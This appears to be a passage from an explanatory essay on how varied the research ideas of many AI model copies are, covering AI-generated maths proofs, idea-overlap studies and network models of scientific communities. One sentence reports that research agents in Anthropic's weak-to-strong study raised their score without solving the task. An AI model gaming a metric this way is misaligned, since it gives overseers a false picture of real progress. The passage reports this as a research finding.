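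The manuscripts without Lean proofs are much less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that paper. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious.

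Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and told New Scientist that only seven struck him as notable and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee quotes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

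AI systems can help with the checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies an AI tool called OSVerify to eleven OpenAI preprints that claim major results. The tool found a significant mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI's own review had missed them all, although the main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error that affected three places in a draft proof after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing wrong.

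Outsiders have confirmed that many of the ideas are worth taking seriously, but they haven't confirmed most of the collection. When a person has to read each result, checking can easily fall months behind a model that produces one in hours.

### Better values, new combinations and new concepts

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch mostly found better values within an existing framework, such as an arrangement that fits one more ball or a better training setting. The new tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents wrote for themselves also stayed within an existing framework, although the agents weren't told which tools to add.

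The mathematical proofs go further, though usually by combining known ideas. Xie's most common pattern was applying an established method in a new setting. One manuscript uses a 1983 theorem about geometrical maps to answer a famous question about a group, an algebraic structure that describes symmetries. Another applies a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to number theory. These proofs are good evidence that AI systems can connect ideas across a large literature.

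There is also some evidence that AI systems can solve problems people have neglected. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. These results support the claim that some solvable problems stay unsolved because people neglect them, though the problems here were mostly minor.

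For Problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could be as close as you like to needing only two colours and still need infinitely many. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the network is close enough to needing only two. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary, so a person could presumably have found it. Perhaps few people tried to prove the opposite of what Erdős expected. A company with many copies of an AI could assign some of them to try to prove the unpopular side of every question.

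Xie graded several ideas as new, including the one behind the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But these are techniques within proofs, and Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, which changed how mathematicians approach whole areas of geometry and number theory. The survey isn't conclusive, since it covers only about a tenth of the families, an AI system did the first reading of each one, and Xie regards the grades as provisional. Still, it covered prominent problems, which seem a sensible place to look for a major concept.

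It may be too soon to expect one. Mathematicians often need years to work out which part of a proof matters most, and Bloom has already found a more natural way to understand the disproof of problem 1 by recasting it in terms of regular grids of points. A few results have also begun to lead to others. Xie has used a lemma from one manuscript to extend its result to a wider class of circuits, though the proof is to appear in a separate paper. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its May 2026 result on distances between points has already inspired further work.

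The clearest change so far is in how mathematicians work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. Other mathematicians now spend their time reading and correcting AI proofs. None of this amounts to a new set of methods for a field, like the one AlexNet gave computer vision.

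The Erdős tests also left out the work of coming up with questions, because Bloom supplied them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. Finding a new AI paradigm would probably involve a lot of this kind of discovery, since nobody can say in advance what the new method should be.

OpenAI's model may have posed some of the questions in the October release itself. Several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

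## How much the ideas of copies of one model overlap

If AI systems choose their own research questions, copies of one model may often choose the same ones, because their shared weights give them the same knowledge and habits. Their choices will sometimes differ, since a language model picks each word partly at random and the copies may have different instructions and histories. But these differences may be small compared with those between people who have had different teachers and jobs.

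### Counting the directions that copies cover

Suppose each copy picks a research direction on its own, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that it picks direction *i*. As with long shots, the chance that at least one of *N* copies picks it is 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴺ. The average number of directions that at least one copy picks is therefore

the sum, over all directions *i*, of 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᴺ

If 1,000 copies of a model each choose one of 1,000 equally popular research directions, they cover about 632 of them, because some choose the same one by chance. If ten favourites instead get 90 per cent of the choices and the other 990 directions share the rest evenly, the copies cover only about 105.

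| Copies | All directions equally popular | Ten favourites attract 90% of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 639 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When copies favour some directions, it takes about ten times as many copies to cover the same number of directions, because each copy is about ten times less likely to pick any particular unpopular one. A million copies cover all the directions with or without favourites, but no number of copies would find an additional direction that each copy has zero probability of picking.

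### Skewed choices and shared blind spots

Copies of one model can overlap in two ways. They may pick some directions much less often than others, but running enough copies solves this because some of them will pick the rare directions. They may also share a blind spot, a direction that no copy would ever pick, however many are run.

Skew toward popular ideas need not waste many resources. If generating an idea takes far fewer resources than testing it, an owner can ask for a million ideas, merge the duplicates and test each distinct idea once. Duplicates then waste only the resources used to generate them. Extra copies working in a popular direction can also be useful, because a direction includes many ideas and the copies may try different ones.

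A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so it could in principle produce any idea, but some are too unlikely to appear in practice. An idea that needs six choices in a row, each with a 1 per cent chance, has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, and a million copies would almost certainly miss it. A common setting called top-p makes some ideas impossible by discarding the least likely words at every step.

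It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it rarely proposes a research direction or never would. If a direction is missing from 10,000 independent ideas, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any one idea proposing it is below about 3 in 10,000, but can't tell whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or zero. If people have missed the direction too, nobody would know to look for it.

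### Duplicates among 4,000 research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made an early measurement of this overlap in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model long since superseded, for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. All the ideas had to be about new ways to prompt language models. To encourage variety, they gave the model ten randomly chosen papers on the topic each time, the titles of its earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat them.

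They then used a program to turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic, or 5 per cent, were not duplicates. Each batch contained fewer non-duplicates than the last, and their total number eventually levelled off.

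Yet expert reviewers who didn't know the source of the ideas rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those from 49 human researchers. A model can have original ideas and still keep repeating them, and someone who sees only its best idea won't notice the repetition.

The plateau looks like a blind spot, but it could be a severe skew, where the model produces further ideas too rarely for them to show up in 4,000 attempts. The counting method may also have contributed. If only 1 in 1,000 pairs of different ideas scored above the 0.8 threshold by accident, a new idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would have a 63 per cent chance of being counted as a duplicate. Si and colleagues chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, which makes an error on any one pair less likely, but even rare errors add up over so many comparisons.

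### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Measurements on ordinary requests are less informative about research, but they cover many more models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. For 79 per cent of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity between the answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models answered a request for a motto with the same nine words.

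*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores look high only because the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. A fairer baseline is the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8.

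This removes much, but not all, of the original effect. Pairs of answers in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* also calls its comparison "not a matched baseline".

Schaeffer and colleagues counted the ideas themselves, which is more useful for judging a mass search. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. With such a long tail, more attempts will keep turning up unusual answers. Most of the rare comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85 per cent. So asking one copy for a long list may produce more variety than asking many copies for one idea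 each.

They had no human answers to compare with, because they suspected that language models had written most of the ones they collected online. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of human answers. They gave 23 models 390 requests from the collection, in 13 languages, each with about three human answers. The table puts their averages beside the typical scores from the critique. Both groups used the same embedding program, but different requests and models, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little.

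| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, two people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, models expressing different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, two different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, one model answering twice | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

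People's answers were clearly more varied than the models'. Some of the difference may be in style rather than ideas, since people also write in more varied ways. The models' answers were about four times as long, but length doesn't fully explain the difference. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and compared the wording directly, the gap between one model and several people barely changed.

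On this evidence, the ideas of copies of one model overlap more than people's ideas do, but perhaps by less than the first reports suggested. None of the three studies covered the choice of a research direction, which a copy would make after reading papers and seeing experimental results.

### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic ran such a test in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

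In the main version, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. A small model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a model about eight times its size learned from those labels. The aim was for the student to do much better than its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

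If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the answers right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80 per cent, a method that brings the student to 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 agent-hours of work cost about $18,000. Each agent designed and ran its own experiments in a separate computing environment, and all could read one another's findings and code. No training run took more than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

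The comparison isn't entirely fair. The agents worked for many more hours than two people could in a week, and they could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. They also found ways to raise the score without solving the task. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new data. They tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

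They also compared two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent had its own broad research direction, and in the other, the agents chose for themselves. To measure variety, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions, or combining several models. They calculated the entropy of the agents' choices, which is higher the more evenly the agents are spread across the families. Nine agents in nine families have an entropy of 3.2 bits, while eight in one family and one in another have 0.5 bits.

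Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Agents with assigned directions kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a better score. Variety may help research agents more generally. *FML-bench* (2025) compared agents that used the same language model in different ways, and those that explored more widely tended to do better.

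Several directions worked that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. They describe five quite different methods that recovered between 0.62 and 0.93 of the gap, all far above the human-tuned result. One favours training examples whose labels match those of similar examples, and another starts with the examples the teacher is most confident about. This is direct evidence that experts can wrongly dismiss a direction and that agents can show they were wrong, although all of these methods refine the training of an existing kind of model.

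The success didn't carry over to a large system. Wen and colleagues took one of the top methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small test, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, because they tried only one simple way of extracting the larger model's own judgements. They may be right, but so far the 0.97 result has been shown only for small models.

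### Giving each copy its own direction

The evidence that assigned directions help comes from a single pair of teams. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports no gain in a similar test. Teams of five agents looked for ways to make a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts that get round its safeguards. Some teams started with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea and some with none, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were too small to separate the three kinds. The agents given different ideas soon settled into the same family of methods.

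A starting point evidently isn't enough to prevent overlap if agents are free to leave it, and shared notes aren't enough either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that could see each other's completed work and still built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other. One agent had posted a claim to the second feature, but the other hadn't reread the notes. An owner who had to approve every experiment could prevent this, but approval that was too strict would also stop an agent from following up a surprising result.

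The assignments should probably be broad. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. The pool was skewed towards self-training, and further rounds of generation and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many sensible-sounding ideas also failed in practice, and agents working through a fixed list kept spending time on them.

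People writing the list of research directions may leave out what people have always left out, and a list written by the model will reflect the model's own biases. The model's owner could instead build the list mechanically, for instance by pairing every part of a neural network with every field of mathematics. Most of the pairs would be silly, but a copy would look at each one once.

Less specific instructions also make ideas more varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4o's product ideas became more varied when researchers gave it different personas and constraints. They became much less varied when each came from a separate session, which fits the evidence from the metaphors. People working without AI still produced the most varied ideas.

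A test with 24 ideas can show little overlap even if a million ideas would overlap heavily. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports that 24 research directions generated for different researchers fell into 22 distinct groups. By the coverage formula, we would expect about the same result if the model were choosing evenly among only 130 directions, and a thousand copies would then produce nearly all of them. Two duplicates are too few for a reliable estimate, and a model that favors some directions could have many more that it rarely produces.

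### Mixing models from different developers

A company could also use several base models, which is easy to do. In the multilingual comparison, switching between models closed a little over half of the gap between one model and a group of people.

Using different models may help less with blind spots. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of research directions. If they miss them independently, together they will miss only 1 per cent. If they learned from much the same text, they may both miss nearly the same 10 per cent. *IDEAFix* (2026) gives some reason to expect this overlap. Different prompts made individual ideas rarer, but models from different providers still drew on a shared range of ideas, heavily weighted towards digital technology.

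There are also few strong models to choose from. A company with a million copies of ten models has ten sets of habits to draw on. Adding a model trained on quite different material, such as the video that the world-model companies are collecting, would probably help more than adding another trained mainly on the web.

### Training copies apart

An owner can give copies of a model different weights by fine-tuning them separately, which means training each one a little further on different examples. How much this helps depends on whether fine-tuning can add new ideas or only make existing ones more common.

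Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. They fine-tuned a small model on about 1,000 examples, including one new metaphor for each of five topics. When the new metaphor used the model's favourite comparison, that comparison accounted for 48 to 92 per cent of its later answers. When it used the sixth favourite, the share was only 1 to 12 per cent. The model didn't pick up comparisons to food at all, such as time as a sandwich, though it did learn the sandwich comparison when the training data repeated it five to seven times.

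Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness begins in pretraining and that later tuning mostly brings it out. The last result suggests a way around this, but only for someone who already knows which idea is missing, because nobody can write training examples of an unknown paradigm. An owner could still train one copy on control engineering and another on neuroscience, in the hope that they notice different things.

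Training can also widen a model's range. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model trained specifically to have original research ideas. Before the training, its proposals were about as varied as if they were spread evenly over 5.2 of seven broad kinds of research, compared with 6.6 afterwards. Because those seven kinds were known in advance, this is evidence against skew but only weak evidence about blind spots.

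Training for success alone tends to narrow the range of a model's ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's research ideas, and late in the training two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 sampled. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that models tuned more heavily to people's preferences gave a narrower range of research proposals, and that the proposals weren't much better. They also found that communication between agents can narrow the range further.

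### Letting copies build up different histories

Copies with identical weights will still diverge if they read different papers and run different experiments, but they may not do this on their own. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes agents from one model that began a search with nearly identical queries, found the same documents and kept searching in similar ways. In one case, all four agents sent the same first query, found the same wrong answer and never recovered.

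The owner should therefore make the copies differ at the beginning, when a small change has the largest effect. But an agent with a long history can get stuck in what *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) calls an "idea basin", and clearing its conversation while keeping its files helps it get out. For variety, each copy has to remember enough to differ from the others but not so much that it gets stuck.

### Could AI teams become more varied than human ones?

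Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects fine-tuning and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because developers can change a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a brain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) accepts that AI copies are currently much less diverse than people, and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that even a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

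He gives no date, and the evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, but his argument seems sound as a claim about what is possible. A developer willing to pay could train a thousand models, each on a different selection of the literature, whereas people can't choose which textbooks they were brought up on.

A mass search could also succeed with copies that vary less than people do. If a copy is ten times less likely than a person to try an unusual direction, ten times as many copies make up for it, and the forecasts of millions of copies allow for far more than that. Trammell's more varied teams would matter most for directions that today's models would never try.

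## How sharing results changes what a group of researchers explores

Copies that start in different directions may converge on the same one once they can read one another's results. Sharing saves a group from repeating failed experiments and spreads good methods quickly. It can also spread a misleading result to everyone at once, so that the whole group gives up a good idea. Economists and philosophers have studied this trade-off since the 1990s, mostly with simple models of human scientists.

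### How a group can abandon the better treatment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, uses a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. Every round has three steps:

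1. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the others use the old one.
2. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
3. Each updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the old one. So if every researcher's belief that the new method is better falls below 0.5, nobody collects any more evidence about it, and the group never goes back to it.

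Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the belief divided by one minus the belief. Suppose a bad result has a 40 per cent chance if the new method is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. Each bad result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and each good result multiplies them by one and a half.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, start with beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. It is in fact better. C and D try it, and both get bad results, which has a 16 per cent chance. If all four see both results, even D's belief falls to 0.46, and the group abandons the better treatment for good.

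Now suppose the four sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and see only their neighbours' results. C and D aren't neighbours, so D sees only one bad result and carries on. The table continues the example with a run of good results.

| Round | Tests of the new treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | C and D, both bad | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
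| 2 | D, good | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 3 | D, good | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 4 | D, good | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | B and D, both good | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

After round 5, all four prefer the better treatment. But D was lucky, because one more bad result in round 2 would have ended the tests. If D were the only one testing, the chance of never giving up after round 1 would be one in three, compared with zero for the fully connected group.

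### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Zollman simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, running each of three networks 10,000 times. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and see results only from the two people beside them. The wheel is a cycle in which one researcher also exchanges results with everybody. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle was the slowest.

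Bala and Goyal had already found something similar in an infinitely long line of researchers. The researchers always learn the truth if each sees only the results of the people on either side. They can fail to learn it if everyone also sees the results of the same few people, called a "royal family". Zollman concludes that the harm comes from the number of links rather than from having someone at the centre, because the complete network did even worse than the wheel.

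He then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the networks of six, success rates ranged from about 80 to about 90 per cent, and the slowest network took several times as long as the fastest. Most of the best performers had just enough links to connect everyone. After disappointing results, four times as many researchers changed method in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

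This pattern, in which a group that shares less settles on the truth more often but more slowly, is now called the Zollman effect.

### Stubbornness and stomach ulcers

In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman made both methods uncertain and varied how stubborn the researchers were. Each researcher's starting belief works like a memory of past patients. A researcher who remembers four successes and four failures, and then sees eight successes in 12 new patients, expects a success rate of (4 + 8)/(8 + 12), or 60 per cent. One who remembers 50 of each expects only 58/112, or 52 per cent.

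The cycle did best again when starting beliefs were weak. When they were very strong, equivalent to thousands of remembered patients, the complete network did best. Stubbornness kept both methods in use, and seeing so many results eventually changed researchers' minds. Stubborn researchers in a cycle often hadn't agreed even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that a group needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that ways of maintaining diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

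His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Two bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and by 1900 several others had seen bacteria in stomachs. But in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. Most researchers then dropped the idea and worked on controlling stomach acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently successfully, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria again in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

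The example fits the model only partly, because Palmer's error came from his method rather than bad luck. He used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well, so repeating his test on another 1,000 patients would probably have given the same answer. Less communication would have helped only if some of the researchers who missed his paper had used a different stain. A million copies of one AI model that all chose the same standard test could make the same mistake, however much data they collected.

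### How often less sharing helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested Zollman's model under a much wider range of conditions. In his original simulations, the old method worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the new method produces one extra success on average, while chance typically changes the number of successes by about 16.

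The cycle's advantage shrank quickly as the methods became easier to tell apart. For groups of ten, it was less than 2 percentage points when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5 per cent. It also shrank when researchers collected more data in each round or the group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle was always right but took 1,977.

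Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle performed better when researchers did this 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network performed better at 35 per cent. Here too, the difference faded as the problem got easier. They conclude that making researchers more stubborn or more exploratory is a better remedy than cutting communication, because the group can still learn quickly.

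Even a group of a million copies could be subject to the Zollman effect, because the effect depends on how many of them test a particular idea. In the simulations, about half the researchers start out using the new method. In practice, a long-shot idea might get a handful of copies and a few small training runs, and its advantage might be hard to see in a small model. A large company could therefore be running thousands of small searches, each about as fragile as the four medical researchers' search.

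### Drilling for oil with and without neighbours

The Bala-Goyal model has only two options, whereas researchers looking for a new paradigm face very many. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a search through possible solutions on a "rugged" landscape, one with many peaks of different heights. Their agents copied a neighbour who was doing better, and otherwise tried small changes of their own. Well-connected groups improved quickly but soon gathered on a single peak, while less connected groups kept exploring and eventually found better solutions to complex problems.

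*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map of a desert for oil. In each of 15 rounds, players could see where three others had drilled and what they had found. The experiments used eight networks. Every player had three neighbours in each, but information took more steps to cross some networks than others. Groups earned more in the networks where information spread faster, even on complex maps. Mason and Watts think this was because people copied only partly and inaccurately, so they stayed spread out even when information travelled fast.

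The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the games. The average distance between players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps, and each extra step was associated with a loss of 4.65 points. If each game is treated as independent, a link at least this strong would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. But the games used only eight networks, and comparing the networks' averages raises that figure to about 8 per cent.

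In other experiments with people, groups that shared less did better. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models, a task much closer to AI research than drilling for oil is. Groups with networks that spread information more slowly consistently found better solutions. The review *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover increasingly advanced chemical compounds. Groups that worked in pairs and swapped members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout.

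How people use what they see may explain much of the disagreement. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which well-connected groups did better when members adopted the most common solution, and less connected groups did better when members copied the best performer. That fits the data scientists, who only switched to better solutions. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that groups whose members only copy often do worse than people working alone, while groups that combine different perspectives benefit from being well connected. Zollman (2025), a review of the field, concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

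A research agent that reads a leaderboard and builds on the top entry is copying the best performer. On this evidence, it should see less of what others are doing than an agent that reads about a failed method to repair it or combine it with another.

### Followers and mavericks

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's 2009 landscape model compares two ways of using other people's results. Each square on a grid is an approach to a topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist could learn there. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and can see only the squares next to them. Followers move to an explored square if it is higher than their own, while mavericks prefer unexplored squares.

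In the simulations, mavericks explored the hills much more successfully than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a group of followers helped the followers too. Like followers, mavericks need to know where others have been, but they use this information to go somewhere else, much as novelty search uses its archive. Sharing can therefore make a group more varied if its members use what they learn to avoid one another's work.

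Later work weakened the argument for mavericks. In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson reported that Weisberg and Muldoon's program hadn't applied the followers' rule as they described it, which made followers look worse than they should have. They also argued that seeking novelty needn't be the best strategy, and that learning from others may bring little benefit on more complex landscapes. That same year, Johanna Thoma objected to letting scientists move only to neighbouring squares. In her version, a mix of explorers and followers could do best if they knew enough about one another's work and could move far enough.

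### What AI agents do with one another's results

He and colleagues had groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play a version of the oil game. They used the same eight networks and made 60 new maps on which the best spot was worth 100 points. For comparison, they tested two programs that use statistics to estimate the most promising place to drill.

The copies made nearly identical choices before they had exchanged anything. In the first round, 7,677 of 7,680 choices were the exact centre of the map. He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling each copy to start at a random place. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, whereas the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points.

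| Searchers | Games in which someone found a spot worth at least 99 points | How often they copied a neighbour | Average distance apart in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual instructions | 25–54% | 77% | 2–3 squares |
| Language model, random start | 62–76% | 86% | 2–3 squares |
| Statistical programs | 91–99% | 74–75% | 2–3 squares |
| People, on different maps | Not comparable | 54% | 10 squares |

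The ranges in the second column cover maps of different difficulty. The statistical programs copied about as often as the language model but did much better, so copying alone doesn't explain the model's poor results. The programs' copying was far more closely associated with high payoffs. The language model seems to have often moved to its neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to how well they were doing.

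The model's copies did slightly better in faster networks when they started at random places. With the usual instructions, the network made no clear difference. This isn't good evidence that a mass search should share everything, because the comparison uses the average payoff of all agents over 15 rounds. Exploring a poor area lowers that average, but a company looking for a new paradigm would care mainly about the best result any agent found.

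*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied the amount of sharing more widely. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played six games of 20 rounds with 0 to 90 links between them. A link let one copy see another's past choices, but not its payoffs. In a game about finding the best of several unknown options, groups with more links tended to do better. In a game where each copy could profit from the others' contributions without contributing itself, groups did best with no links, because seeing others withhold contributions led more copies to do the same.

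The discovery game's result doesn't contradict Zollman's. Ilami and Heydari gave later rounds less weight, so their measure favors speed, and well-connected groups are faster in his model too. They also tested only one small model. The other game may point to a risk of rewarding agents individually. Exploring lowers an agent's own reward but informs everyone else, so each agent could leave the exploring to the others.

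### When a failed part rules out a good whole

Sharing results helps most when one agent's failure rules out many options for the others. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much agents need to share in different kinds of search. If they are guessing a password, each wrong guess rules out only itself, so sharing only prevents repetition. If each step needs the result of the last, sharing doesn't help at all. Sharing helps most when every candidate is a combination of parts and one bad part rules out every combination that contains it.

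Suppose each wrong candidate turns into *b* new ones in every round, and each result an agent receives has a chance *q* of ruling out any particular wrong one. If the agent hears from *d* others, the number of wrong candidates changes in each round by a factor of about

*b*(1 − *q*)ᵈ

With *b* = 2 and *q* = 1/8, wrong candidates slowly multiply when a researcher hears from five others (a factor of 1.03) but die out when a researcher hears from six (0.90). A few links can therefore help a group greatly, leaving little need for more.

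Zheng and colleagues tested this with 40 agents on three problems, including finding which forces govern a simulated physical system. Each agent could communicate with 0, 8, 16, 24 or all 39 of the others. Simple rule-based agents behaved much as the formula predicts, but agents based on four language models followed it less closely. They sometimes failed to tell their neighbours what they had found, and tended to follow one another or pursue whichever candidates looked best to them individually.

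The theory also assumes that testing one part shows whether every combination containing it will work. This would have been false for diffusion models, where neither of the two important changes worked alone. A group relying on this assumption would have discarded both and never tried them together. It would be safer for agents to record what they tested each change with and leave untested combinations open.

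### Ordering copies to persist

The Zollman effect depends on researchers starting with different beliefs, which copies with the same weights may not do. If every copy gives a new method a 45 per cent chance of being better, none will try it, no matter who sees whose results. At 55 per cent, they will all try it and neglect the alternatives. The owner has to create the differences. Random first moves did this in the oil game, and assigned directions did it in Anthropic's study, where all the agents shared a forum.

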